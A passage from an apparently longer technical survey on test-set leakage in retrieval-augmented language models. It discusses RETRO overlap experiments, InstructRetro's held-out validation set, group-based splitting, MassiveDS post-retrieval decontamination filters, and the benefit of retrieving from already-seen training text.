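Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, examined how much the input and its retrieved neighbours must overlap in training before a model learns to use the neighbours. They added RETRO's retrieval layers to a GPT model with 345 million parameters and continued its pretraining on the Pile.

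They trained one version without neighbours and nine with different limits on overlap, ranging from fewer than 12 shared tokens to all 64. For each chunk, they retrieved 20 neighbours, discarded those above the limit, and gave the model the two remaining neighbours with the most overlap, or blanks if too few were left. All versions trained on the same input text, and at test time all received neighbours without an overlap limit.

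The limit applied to the number of tokens, in any order, that a neighbour and its continuation shared with the query chunk. It restricted copying only indirectly, because a neighbour that resembles the query chunk often continues like the next chunk, which is the one the model had to predict.

After 4,000 training steps, perplexity was about the same for the version limited to fewer than 32 tokens and all those with stricter limits. It was clearly lower at the next limit, fewer than 38, and fell further as the limit rose. With more training, all versions with a limit of 38 or higher reached similar perplexities, the lowest being 5.6. Those with stricter limits never got below about 10, even though they received the same neighbours at test time. The version limited to fewer than 38 tokens took noticeably longer to improve than those with looser limits, but raising the limit beyond 51 made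 little difference.

The change was surprisingly abrupt. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann report that neighbours shared an average of 26 tokens with the query at the limit of 32 and 28 at the limit of 38. This small difference probably does not explain why one model learned to use its neighbours and the other did not. The minority of neighbours with 32 to 37 shared tokens may have mattered more, because they gave the model the clearest benefit from attending to retrieved text.

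More overlap also made training more efficient. In other runs, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann replaced one of the four retrieved chunks (two neighbours and their continuations) with a paraphrase of the query chunk. Models that had needed about 5,000 steps to approach their lowest perplexity now needed about 3,000, or 40% fewer. The version limited to fewer than 32 tokens, which had previously failed to use its neighbours, learned to do so after about 5,500 steps. However, the lowest perplexity rose from 5.6 to 6.1, and the 40% saving excludes the compute an 8-billion-parameter model used to write the paraphrases.

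Learning to use neighbours helped models answer questions as well as lower their perplexity. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of search questions, and supplied relevant passages as neighbours. In the runs with paraphrases, models that had learned to use their neighbours gave the exact answer about 11% of the time, roughly twice as often as a model that had not. The skill that lets a model exploit leaked text can therefore also help it find an answer in a legitimate source.

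These results suggest that removing near-duplicates from the training database would not prevent a model from later benefiting from leaked test text. The version limited to fewer than 38 shared tokens never trained on neighbours that closely matched its queries, yet it eventually performed about as well as the version without a limit, apparently because it had learned from partial matches to use much closer ones. The experiment covers only one model size and starts from a pretrained model, so a RETRO trained from scratch might behave differently. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann also did not measure how much of the drop in perplexity from about 10 to 5.6 came from copies of test text, so an evaluator would still have to remove such copies from the test-time database.

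## InstructRetro: a validation set kept out of all three stores

A model can learn to copy from its neighbours even when its training database contains no close copies, so an evaluator has to keep test text out of the database used for testing. For InstructRetro, Wang and colleagues set aside 1% of their corpus as a validation set and kept it out of pretraining, continued pretraining and the retrieval database. They also trained a control model to separate the effect of retrieval from that of extra training. The split's weakness is that it works document by document, so a copy of a validation document counts as a different document.

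### Three models of each size

The corpus contains about 1.2 trillion tokens of English text from web pages, news, conversations, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues pretrained ordinary GPT models with 823 million to 43 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. They then continued training two versions of each model on the same additional 100 billion tokens, with the same schedule. One version remained an ordinary language model, while the other gained RETRO's encoder and retrieval layers and used two retrieved neighbours for each 64-token chunk. The new layers brought the largest retrieval model to 48 billion parameters.

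When Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to a trained model, they froze the original weights. Turning retrieval off therefore restored the original model, which made it a fair baseline. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, which gave lower validation perplexity in a test with the 823-million-parameter model. The control is necessary because their retrieval model also learned from the additional 100 billion tokens, and a comparison with the original GPT would attribute that learning to retrieval.

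Suppose the original GPT has a perplexity of 8.0, the continued GPT 7.9 and the retrieval model 7.0. The retrieval model's loss is 0.134 nats lower than the original's, but 0.013 nats of that come from additional training. Only the remaining 0.121 nats can be due to retrieval.

### What each exclusion prevents

A leak would affect different models and lead to a different false conclusion depending on which store it entered. The shares in the table rest on the assumption that the two training stages split the corpus between them at random, without repeating any text.

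| Store from which validation text was not excluded | Share of validation text it would contain | Models with a perplexity that is too low | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | About 92% | All three | The models predict new text better than they do |
| Continued-pretraining data | About 8% | Continued GPT and retrieval model | Further training helps with new text more than it does |
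| Retrieval database | 100% | Retrieval model only | Retrieval helps with new text more than it does |

A leak into pretraining would probably have a modest effect. In the OLMo 2 1B experiment, one exposure lowered the loss on a document by about 0.02 nats. The same reduction here would make perplexity about 2% too low. Larger models memorise more, so the leak would also exaggerate the benefit of model size. It might make retrieval look less useful, because the models would already have memorised some of the text that retrieval could help them predict.

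A leak into continued pretraining would reach much less of the validation set. If exposure lowered the loss on each leaked document by 0.02 nats, the average loss would fall by less than 0.002 nats. Even such a small error could matter when judging the value of the extra training, because the continued GPT improved only slightly on the original. The risk would be greater if the developers repeated the leaked text, and exposure late in training can raise benchmark scores considerably.

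The third exclusion matters most for measuring the retrieval gain. If the database contained the validation documents, the retrieval model could copy them and reach a loss close to zero, while neither GPT model would benefit. The control would not reveal the problem because it never searches the database.

The paper's main text states twice that the database leaves out the validation set, but an appendix describes the database as the whole pretraining corpus. The reported size of 19 billion chunks fits both descriptions, since the corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens makes 18.75 billion chunks with the validation set and 18.56 billion without it. The appendix probably just omits the exclusion.

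### The perplexity result

At every model size, the continued GPT had slightly lower perplexity than the original, and the retrieval model had much lower perplexity than both. Wang and colleagues give these perplexities only in a chart. They report that the retrieval model roughly matched or outperformed GPT models with four times as many parameters, and that its advantage did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters.

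Additional training therefore explains little of the gain. The added layers increased the number of parameters by only about 10%, far too little to match a model four times larger. The control was trained on the same number of tokens but with less computation, because training the largest model with retrieval took 31% more GPU hours than continuing to train the GPT. The extra computation probably matters little too, since 100 billion tokens of ordinary training had barely improved the GPT.

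The experiment also avoids a problem with RETRO's original baseline, which had trained on only a small part of the text that RETRO could search. Here, the continued GPT had trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, as many as the database holds, so the retrieval model had access to little text that the control had not trained on. Wang and colleagues do not state how often they sampled each source, so it is unclear how evenly the training covered the corpus.

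The control cannot show how much of the gain depends on retrieving text at test time, because training with retrieval may also have improved the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this after instruction tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. On eight question-answering and reading tasks, the retrieval model scored on average 6% higher than the tuned control when the retrieval model's encoder was on, and 7% higher when it was off. Both models received the relevant documents in their prompts. A perplexity test with retrieval turned off would help separate the two effects, but the published comparison does not include one.

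The 1% exclusion protects only the perplexity results. The question-answering scores come from public benchmarks, whose questions could be anywhere in the corpus.

### An earlier study with an unexplained split

The same group had already compared models with and without retrieval on a smaller scale. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023), they trained GPT and RETRO models from scratch on the same 330-billion-token corpus for the same number of steps. Validation perplexities for the three smaller sizes were as follows:

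| GPT parameters | RETRO parameters | GPT perplexity | RETRO perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 | 27% |
| 357 million | 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 | 24% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 | 20% |

Each of the two smaller RETRO models slightly outperformed the next larger GPT, which had two to three times as many parameters. The gain from retrieval shrank from 0.31 to 0.23 nats as the models grew, perhaps because larger models store more of the corpus in their weights.

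These results are harder to interpret than InstructRetro's because the paper calls the validation set held out but does not state how the team chose it or whether they kept it out of the database. They built the database from "the whole pretraining dataset", which might or might not include the validation documents.

If validation chunks could routinely retrieve themselves and their continuations, RETRO's perplexity would have been close to 1, not 12.99. So the team must have kept the validation documents out of the database or prevented the model from retrieving them. But neither precaution would have removed copies of those documents elsewhere in the corpus.

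### Copies under other document IDs

Suppose a validation document has exactly one copy elsewhere in the corpus. If an evaluator selects 1% of documents at random, the copy has a 1% chance of also landing in the validation set and a 99% chance of staying in the data for training and retrieval. With c copies, the chance that at least one stays there is

P = 1 − 0.01ᶜ

or 99.99% for two copies. A larger validation set hardly helps. If it contained 10% of the corpus, a single copy would still end up on the other side 90% of the time.

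A random split therefore leaves almost all duplication in place. Lee and colleagues found a near-duplicate in the training set for 4.6% of C4 validation examples. If 4.6% of documents in a corpus had one copy each and 1% of the corpus were held out at random, about 4.55% of validation documents would have a copy on the training side. In InstructRetro, 1% of the corpus is about 12 billion tokens, so the same rate would leave roughly 550 million validation tokens with a copy in the database, assuming the duplicated documents are of average length.

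The earlier study provides numbers for estimating the effect. If 4.6% of its validation tokens had copies in the database, the smallest GPT predicted these tokens no better than the rest, and RETRO's loss on them was 0.2 nats, they would contribute about 0.12 nats of the 0.31-nat gain. Retrieval would then have reduced perplexity by 18% on the remaining text, compared with the measured 27% across all the text. The real distortion is probably smaller, since RETRO would not find every copy and some copies would differ from the original. The duplication rate in this corpus is unknown.

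*InstructRetro* does not mention deduplication, near-copies or neighbours from the same document. Wang and colleagues may still have removed duplicates, or used sources that other teams had already cleaned. The earlier paper refers readers to the report on another model, Megatron-Turing NLG, for a description of its corpus.

NVIDIA, where most of the team worked, released the code. The documentation covers a later version than the one released with the paper, so it is only indirect evidence of what the team did. According to NVIDIA's documentation page for *core.datasets.retro.db.build*, the chunk database leaves out chunks that contain no tokens after conversion to BERT's format. The page describes no other filter and no deduplication step, but developers may deduplicate the text before they run this code.

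The documentation is clearer about neighbours from the same document. NVIDIA's *core.datasets.retro.query.query* describes a step that removes every neighbour with the same document ID as the query, the rule Borgeaud and colleagues used in training. This step has no effect for a validation document that is already absent from the database, because no stored chunk can have its ID. Reprints have different IDs, so they can still be retrieved. The model reads only two neighbours per chunk, and both could easily be reprints.

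### A random split described as free of overlap

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid et al., 2026) illustrates how easily separating documents can be mistaken for separating their text. The researchers trained small models on C4, Wikipedia, peS2o (scientific papers), RedPajama-V2 (web pages) and Cosmopedia (synthetic educational text). For each corpus, they shuffled the document indices and took separate slices for training and validation, which they described as "guaranteeing zero overlap".

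The guarantee is only that no document index appears on both sides of the split, so the same text still can. Two reprints of one article have different indices, and if shuffling puts one in a small validation slice, the other will probably fall outside it.

Kricheli and colleagues shuffled the data because Wikipedia's files list articles by creation date and peS2o puts abstracts before full papers, so a validation set taken from the end of a file would contain a different kind of text from the rest. They checked the result by comparing how often runs of one, two and three tokens occur on each side of the split. For C4, the cosine similarity of the two distributions was above 0.998 for all three lengths, where 1 means identical proportions. This confirms that the two sides contain similar language, but it cannot detect leakage, because copies on both sides would, if anything, make the distributions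 more alike.

The mistake does not affect the study's main results, because Kricheli and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to training loss. Their "holdout" for those laws consists of models with other combinations of size and training data, not documents. The same split would be a serious problem in a study of retrieval.

### Splitting by group

To keep copies on one side, an evaluator has to find them before making the split:

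1. Link documents that are near-duplicates or share a long passage, and put all linked documents in one group.
2. Assign whole groups at random to the validation side or the training side.
3. Make one exclusion list of everything on the validation side, including fingerprints of the text as well as document IDs.
4. Apply the list to every training stage, the retrieval index and any precomputed neighbours.
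5. Search the finished training data and database for the validation text, and remove or report any matches.

In the first step, MinHash can link whole documents, and a search for shared runs of 50 tokens can link partial copies. The forty ferry pages and the essay that quotes 150 words of the report would then form one group. The port authority's notice would remain separate if it were worded differently, and it could stay in the database.

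Links can also chain together pages that have nothing in common, as when page A shares a paragraph with page B and B shares another with C. A standard cookie notice could join millions of unrelated pages, so the evaluator should remove such boilerplate before comparing documents. If a group is still too large, it can go to the training side. This makes the validation set less representative of formulaic text, which the evaluator should mention when reporting the score.

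If the ferry group is assigned to validation, scoring all forty pages would give one article too much weight. The evaluator can score a single page and exclude the other 39, along with the essay, from training and retrieval. Deduplicating the entire corpus before splitting it at random is simpler, but developers lose copies they may want for training. In either case, the quality of the split depends on how well the duplicates are found, as the remaining copies in C4 and RealNews show.

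The exclusion list needs text fingerprints, such as hashes of 13-grams, because IDs cover only the files that existed when someone made the list. If another team downloads the ferry report again for continued pretraining, the new copy will have a different ID. The list should also apply to later training stages, even those that seem unrelated to the original corpus. In InstructRetro, for example, the instruction-tuning data included samples from the pretraining corpus. InstructRetro reports perplexities measured before instruction tuning, so a leak at this stage could have affected only later tests.

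According to NVIDIA's *core.datasets.retro.query.multi_split_gpt_dataset*, the split used to prepare the data also limits which samples are available for pretraining. This makes it harder to train on a document that was in the validation set at the previous stage, although it cannot detect a copy under another ID.

Searching a huge database during training would be slow, so NVIDIA's software finds the neighbours beforehand and saves their chunk IDs to disk, with separate directories for training and validation samples. A developer who later removes a leaked document from the index can easily overlook these files, which can still point to the document's chunks. NVIDIA documents a check that the number of saved neighbour entries matches the dataset, but an outdated file could pass a check that only counts entries. The developer should therefore recompute the neighbours whenever the exclusion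 list changes.

The final audit should not rely on the retrieval index alone. Large indexes use compressed vectors, and each search covers only the most promising parts of the database. Wang and colleagues tested their index by searching for 10,000 chunks that were already in it. With the settings they chose, the chunk itself was among the 2,000 closest results 93% of the time. An audit with those settings would miss about 7% of exact copies, even if someone checked all 2,000 results for each chunk, and would probably miss a larger share of edited copies. A slower setting found essentially all of the chunks but took 21 milliseconds per search instead of 4.

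An exact search for long runs of shared text is more reliable for finding copied wording. The evaluator can also report scores at several overlap limits, as Borgeaud and colleagues did, to show how much the retrieval gain depends on remaining matches. Paraphrases will still go undetected. Filtering again at query time can catch some matches that appear only when the model searches, but it cannot undo exposure during training.

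### Base models with undisclosed training data

Wang and colleagues could exclude their validation set from pretraining because they trained the base models themselves. Many developers start from a released model whose training data is secret. They can still exclude a validation set from continued pretraining and the database, but they cannot exclude it from pretraining that is already finished.

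Published information is often too limited to fill this gap. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 developers' flagship models and finds that only nine came with enough information to judge whether test data had leaked. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an overlap analysis or described how they filtered out test data. The review covers results released before September 2024, so it does not describe current models.

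Open training data is much more useful than a summary, because an evaluator can search it for any validation text. Overlap statistics apply only to the test sets the developer checked, usually well-known benchmarks, so they don't apply to a new sample of web pages. Their quality also varies. Zhang and colleagues required a clear description of the method but did not judge how well it worked, and they describe the methods in use as "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive".

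An evaluator can use these statistics to choose a benchmark with little reported overlap if the developer gives a figure for that benchmark and explains what counts as a match. For example, a low figure based on exact 50-character matches would not rule out copies with frequent small edits.

For perplexity, text first published after the base model's training cutoff is usually better, despite the problems with reported cutoffs and reused wording that also affected RETRO's September 2021 articles. The database and the continued pretraining data should contain only text collected before the test articles appeared. Otherwise, the database may include reprints of those articles that the base model could never have seen, which would inflate the retrieval gain.

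Comparing results on older and newer test items can also reveal a possible leak. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces programming problems from before 2021 but none of a set of more recent ones. This strongly suggests memorisation, although ten problems are a small sample and the newer problems may have been harder.

Researchers have also tried to detect leaks without access to the training data. They may check whether a model can complete a test item from its beginning, look for unusually high probabilities on rare words, or test whether the model prefers the published order of a benchmark's items. Zhang and colleagues warn that these methods often work only if the model has seen the text repeatedly, and that a developer could train a model to hide what it has memorised. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked, especially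 for a page that appeared only once in pretraining.

The continued-GPT control is still useful when the pretraining data is secret. If the control and the retrieval model start from the same base model, both inherit whatever it memorised. Validation text leaked into pretraining makes both perplexities too low, but it does not favour the retrieval model as a copy in the database would. It probably makes the measured gain smaller, because the control already predicts the leaked text better than it otherwise would. An evaluator with limited time should therefore check the retrieval database first, and treat the absolute perplexities with more caution than the difference between the two models.

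## MassiveDS: filtering documents after they are retrieved

An exclusion list works well when the evaluator knows the test set before building the index. With a very large database and many test sets, cleaning and indexing the text again for each one takes too much computation. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), Shao, He and colleagues therefore built one index of all the text, searched it, and then removed passages that matched the test data from the search results.

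The MassiveDS database holds 1.4 trillion tokens in passages of at most 256 words. About 83% of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and code. The retrieved passages go into the model's prompt ahead of the test text. This requires no extra layers, so the researchers could test released models such as Llama 2.

### One index for many databases

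Shao and colleagues measured how performance changes with database size. They compared seven sizes, from 1% to 100% of the text, and drew three random samples for each. Building every version separately would have meant embedding about six times as much text as the full database contains, and comparing three filters would have tripled that. They also estimate that deduplicating the whole database with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen, would take 1.5 terabytes of memory and 933 processor hours. MinHash would take more.

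Their pipeline does the expensive work once:

1. An embedding model, Contriever, turns every passage into a vector.
2. For each test query, an exact search returns the 1,000 most similar passages.
3. A filter removes near-duplicates among these candidates, keeping the highest-ranked copy, and removes passages that match the test text.
4. To simulate a smaller database, the software keeps a random share of the remaining candidates. For a database of 10%, each has a one in ten chance of staying.
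5. The three highest-ranked passages go into the prompt, with the best one closest to the query.

Changing the filter or database size requires repeating only the last three steps, on 1,000 passages per query instead of billions. Shao and colleagues report that this reduced the computation by more than an order of magnitude.

To measure perplexity, the MassiveDS evaluation splits the test text into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each window are the search query. The next 512 are the target, and perplexity is calculated from the model's loss on them. The filter compares each retrieved document with the target.

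Filtering documents after retrieval leaves the database unfiltered. Shao and colleagues do not know how large it would be after filtering, so they report its size before filtering. Anyone who downloads MassiveDS also has to filter the search results again for their own test set.

### When filtering afterwards equals filtering first

Suppose the first half of the held-out ferry report is the query, and the search ranks five passages as follows.

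| Rank | Passage | Shares a long run of words with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reprint of the report | Yes |
| 2 | Port authority's notice | No |
| 3 | Essay quoting the report | Yes |
| 4 | 2015 article on the terminal's opening | No |
| 5 | Timetable for a neighbouring route | No |

Filtering the results removes the reprint and the essay, so the model receives the notice, the 2015 article and the timetable. If the evaluator had deleted the reprint and the essay before the search, the model would have received the same three passages in the same order, because each passage's score depends only on that passage and the query.

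If the search had returned just four candidates, only the notice and the 2015 article would have passed the filter. A search over documents that had already been filtered would still have found the timetable.

Suppose the model uses k passages and at least k candidates pass the filter. Any passage outside the candidate list ranks below all the candidates that pass, so the top k passages of the cleaned database must already be in the list.

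This argument requires a fixed removal rule that depends only on the passage and the test text, and it requires that enough candidates remain after filtering. Shao and colleagues' lemma requires only that the search return at least as many candidates as the model needs. They separately discuss the risk that too few will remain, and they chose 1,000 candidates to reduce it.

Random sampling makes a shortage more likely. For the 1% database, Shao and colleagues calculate a 99.73% chance that at least three of 1,000 candidates remain. But their pipeline filters before it samples, so if the filter removed half of the candidates, the chance would fall to about 88%. For databases of 5% and above, a shortage would be very unlikely even with half of the candidates removed.

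The scores must also stay the same when other passages are removed from the database. They do in MassiveDS, because it compares the query with every stored vector. But *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact search over MassiveDS needs more than 12 terabytes of memory to run quickly. The paper's own database, CompactDS, has 380 billion words and uses a compressed, approximate index. Rebuilding such an index after deleting passages could change how it groups the vectors, and therefore the results. Lyu and colleagues filtered the text before indexing it, which is practical for a smaller database and a fixed list of benchmarks.

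### Near-duplicates

Deduplicating after retrieval can give a different result from deduplicating the database in advance, because whether one passage is kept depends on another. Suppose the database has two slightly different versions of the port authority's notice, which rank 2nd and 9th for a query. Deduplicating after retrieval keeps the version at rank 2. Someone who deduplicates the database in advance does not know the query and may keep the other version, which ranks too low to reach the model.

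Shao and colleagues acknowledge a related case, in which only one of two near-duplicates is among the 1,000 candidates. The filter keeps that passage because the other isn't there for comparison, though cleaning the whole database might have removed it. They point out that the final three passages will still not be near-duplicates of each other. Exact duplicates don't cause this problem because they get identical scores, so it makes no difference which one stays.

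The order of deduplication and filtering for test text also matters. Suppose one candidate shares a run of 40 words with the target, and a near-duplicate of it differs only in the twentieth of those words. A filter that removes documents that share a run of 32 words with the target catches the first but not the second. If deduplication comes first and keeps the unedited version, the filter then removes that version, so neither remains. If the filter comes first, the edited version survives and gives the model 39 of the 40 words.

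Deduplication was still worthwhile because RedPajama, an open corpus that supplied most of MassiveDS, had been deduplicated only within its separate parts, which left many copies across them. Without further deduplication, accuracy on Natural Questions levelled off sooner as the database grew, probably because copies of one passage filled more than one of the three retrieval places. Further deduplication had a negligible effect on perplexity.

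### What the filters compare

For question answering, the standard filter removes a passage if its 13-gram Jaccard similarity with the question is at least 0.8. For perplexity, the filter applies the same limit to similarity with the target text, and also removes any passage that shares a long unbroken run of words with the target. RETRO used only the 0.8 limit, but Shao and colleagues found the rule against long shared runs critical for removing near-identical documents.

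The 0.8 limit would miss even an exact copy of part of a 512-token target, because the passages are too short. Such a target is roughly 380 words of English prose and contains about 368 runs of 13 words, while a full 256-word passage contains 244. The copy's similarity to the target is therefore only 244/368, or about 0.66.

The paper gives the length of the shared run as 32 in the main text and the implementation appendix, but as 13 in the appendix that describes the pipeline. The example in the documentation for Shao and colleagues' code also uses 32, so the published results probably do too. The unit is also unclear. The paper describes the limit as 32 of the target's 512 tokens, while the code's documentation counts words, and 32 words are about 43 tokens.

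Anyone repeating the experiment with a 13-word limit would remove many more passages, including some that share only a long title or a standard legal phrase.

### Three levels of filtering

Shao and colleagues ran Llama-2 7B with three levels of decontamination to test how much the filter matters. They show the results only as curves.

| Level | Passages removed in the perplexity test | Effect on perplexity with retrieval |
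|---|---|---|
| None | None | Lowest by a clear margin |
| Standard | Similarity of at least 0.8, or a shared run of 32 | Higher |
| Aggressive | Shared run of 8 | Highest, but still lower than without retrieval |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains come primarily from shared wording, but that passages with similar meaning and little common wording still help. The first conclusion agrees with what Norlund and colleagues found for RETRO and has the same limitation, because shared wording can come from a legitimate source. The second is plausible, but an 8-word limit also lets through paraphrases of the test text and copies with frequent edits. On the project page for *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, they recommend strict decontamination whenever researchers measure perplexity with retrieval.

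The main results use the standard filter. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2 7B on samples of RedPajama and S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, with retrieval from all of MassiveDS or only one part of it.

| Database | RedPajama | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09 | 7.18 |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 4.08 | 6.71 |
| Wikipedia articles from RedPajama | 3.99 | 7.11 |
| GitHub code from RedPajama | 3.95 | 7.11 |
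| arXiv papers from RedPajama | 3.87 | 6.64 |
| MassiveDS | 3.50 | 6.57 |

With the full database, retrieval lowered perplexity by 14% on RedPajama and 8% on S2ORC. These reductions depend heavily on the filter because both test sets come from the same sources as the database. RedPajama supplied most of MassiveDS, which also includes peS2o, a cleaned version of S2ORC. Shao and colleagues do not describe keeping the test documents out of the database, so the filter may have had to remove the test documents themselves as well as copies of them.

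The results for single sources are mixed evidence of how well the filtering worked. On the RedPajama sample, RedPajama's arXiv papers lowered perplexity by 5%, while peS2o, which also consists of scientific papers, hardly lowered it. The difference could be due to leftover matches from the shared source or to file format, since RedPajama's arXiv papers are in LaTeX and those in peS2o are plain text. On S2ORC, the source most closely related to the test set did not help the most, which is some evidence against extensive leakage there.

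Perplexity also fell as the database grew, with no sign of levelling off, and Llama-2 7B with the full database outperformed Llama-2 13B without retrieval. Both findings depend on the standard filter, so, as with RETRO, copies that the filter missed may account for some of the steady improvement.

### Why question answering barely changed

On Natural Questions, the three levels of filtering made little difference. Shao and colleagues suggest that MassiveDS contains less leaked text from this benchmark, which may be true, but the filters were also poorly suited to finding it. The paper's dozen example questions have only eight to ten words each, so none contains a run of 13 words for the standard filter to match. The 8-word rule could match only a page that repeated almost the whole question, or an unusually long answer.

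Copied wording also matters less in a question-answering test. Retrieval from MassiveDS raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 34.6%, and retrieval from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia alone gave the same score. The benchmark's annotators had taken their answers from a 2018 version of Wikipedia. Retrieval is meant to find the article that contains the answer, whereas retrieving that article during a perplexity test on its text would be leakage.

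Filtering slightly lowered accuracy with small databases and raised it with the largest. Accuracy may have improved because some matching passages repeat the question without answering it. Shao and colleagues saw this with very short passages. For the question "when did the eagles win last super bowl?", the top result was "Eagles won the Super Bowl." They removed all passages of fewer than 13 words, which improved accuracy.

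### Filters that consult the answer

In a perplexity test, the filter uses the target, which is the correct answer, to decide which passages the model may read. It could not run in ordinary use, because nobody knows the continuation in advance. It also removes some of the most useful legitimate passages, since a good source often contains the words the model has to predict.

The 8-word rule can remove a useful document and keep a misleading one. Suppose the target report contains "the ferry terminal will close on Friday for repairs", and the port authority's notice uses the same nine words. The rule removes the notice, even though the authority issued it a week before the report. An old notice with "the ferry terminal will close on Monday for repairs" stays, because its longest shared run is six words. The model might receive both notices in ordinary use, but in the filtered test it receives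 only the one with the wrong day, which could make its prediction worse than it would be without retrieval.

Stock phrases can trigger removal, as with the eight-word rule that Drozdov and colleagues applied to kNN-LM, and so can citations. The title of the paper by Shao and colleagues has eight words, so the rule would match two unrelated articles that both cite it.

An invented example shows how far a filtered score could fall below the true value. It groups the targets by the best passage available for each and lists the gain in nats per token. When a filter removes a passage, the next best one gives a gain of 0.05 nats.

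| Best passage available | Share of targets | No filter | Perfect filter | 8-word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 5% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Legitimate source sharing at least 8 words | 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Other legitimate source | 70% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Average gain** | | **0.135** | **0.088** | **0.050** |

The measured gain is 54% too high without a filter and 43% too low with the 8-word filter. The unfiltered and filtered scores therefore give a rough range for the legitimate gain. Leaked paraphrases can still raise the filtered score, so it is not a guaranteed minimum.

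One way to avoid this bias is to compare passages only with the question or query. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this with a database of worked reasoning for mathematics, science and programming problems. Its filter removes documents whose 13-gram similarity with any test question exceeds 0.05. A later check found no retrieved documents above that limit, but the filter had already guaranteed this. Even this low limit would miss a 60-word problem quoted in full in a 2,000-word document, because the similarity would be only 0.024. Many retrieved documents were still close in meaning to the questions. The paper treats this as the goal of retrieval, but a reworded copy of a test problem would also be close in meaning.

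Another option is to judge borderline matches individually. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) audits filters for training data used in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With a permissive similarity threshold, most of the removals in its sample were not contamination. Many were problems built from the same template with different numbers. The paper recommends having a language model judge ambiguous pairs instead of looking for a better threshold. The rate of mistaken removals it found may not apply to web passages, which are less often built from templates.

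Judging passages individually is more practical after retrieval than before it, because only three passages per query reach the model. A judge could also consider evidence that word matching doesn't use, such as the date of the port authority's notice. An evaluator who does this should check some of the passages the filter accepted as well as those it removed, since the accepted passages will include edited copies and paraphrases.

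## Retrieving from text the model was trained on

Even after an evaluator removes every copy of the test text from a retrieval database, the model may have trained on much of the remaining text. Searching that text is reuse, as with the 2015 article about the ferry terminal's opening. If the training data also contained no test text, a lower loss on the held-out ferry report is a real improvement on new text, not a result of leakage.

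When retrieving the 2015 article improves the model's predictions, the database has supplied new information only if the model hasn't trained on that article. Otherwise, it has only given the model better access to text it had already seen. A developer who mistakes better access for new information may spend money collecting documents when the problem is how little the model learned from the old ones. InstructRetro's database came from its own training corpus, so most of its gain must have come from better access.

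### Why familiar text still helps

A model's weights retain very little of a passage that occurred once in pretraining, so retrieving the passage can restore most of what was lost. Models also have trouble using some of what they retain. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer who Plato taught, but often fails when asked who taught Aristotle. It has no difficulty with either question if the sentence is in its prompt.

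Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that a model learns to use information from its training text mainly in the way that text used it, but can use information in its prompt for other purposes. When they gave models an "oracle" search, which always supplies a relevant training example, the models did better on many tests that required using information in a new way. A real search often misses the relevant document, so these results are closer to an upper limit on the benefit of retrieving training text than to an estimate of it.

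### Seen and unseen databases for OLMo 2 models

Singh, Yu and colleagues varied the reuse of pretraining text for retrieval in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They pretrained models based on OLMo 2 in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM, an open corpus of filtered web pages. Their main databases held up to 20 billion tokens from a part of DCLM that the models had not trained on. For each question, they added the five most similar 900-token passages to the prompt.

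They tested the models on nine benchmarks:

- **Reasoning:** CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and StrategyQA.
- **Science questions:** SciQ, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.
- **Factual questions without answer choices:** Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

The main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, so the results do not directly apply to perplexity on running text.

For the three largest sizes (728 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters), Singh and colleagues also tried databases built from the pretraining data. They then divided the gain from an unseen database into two parts:

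access benefit = perplexity without retrieval − perplexity with a seen database

novelty premium = perplexity with a seen database − perplexity with an unseen database

If a model's perplexity is 20 without retrieval, 16 when it retrieves from text it was trained on, and 15 when it retrieves from unseen text, the access benefit is the first drop of 4 and the novelty premium is the further drop of 1. Retrieving from the training text therefore gives 80% of the gain that unseen text gives. In the experiment, it gave 72 to 92%.

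The novelty premium was largest for models with little pretraining and generally approached zero as the number of training tokens per parameter rose. This is plausible because many web pages repeat the same facts, so the more pages a model has been trained on, the fewer new facts the rest contain. The result can't be assumed to hold for databases of recent news or private documents. The unseen pages came from the same corpus as the training data, so they were new documents but probably contained few new facts, whereas a notice issued by a port authority last week would be a new document with new facts.

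### The scaling law

Singh and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts performance from the size of the model, its training data and the database. Written out in full, it is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β − C × n^(−δ) × s^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηr)

The variables are as follows:

- L is the perplexity of the correct answer.
- N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the database.
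- n, s and r are rescaled versions of N, D/N and R.
- The other symbols are constants, fitted separately for each benchmark.

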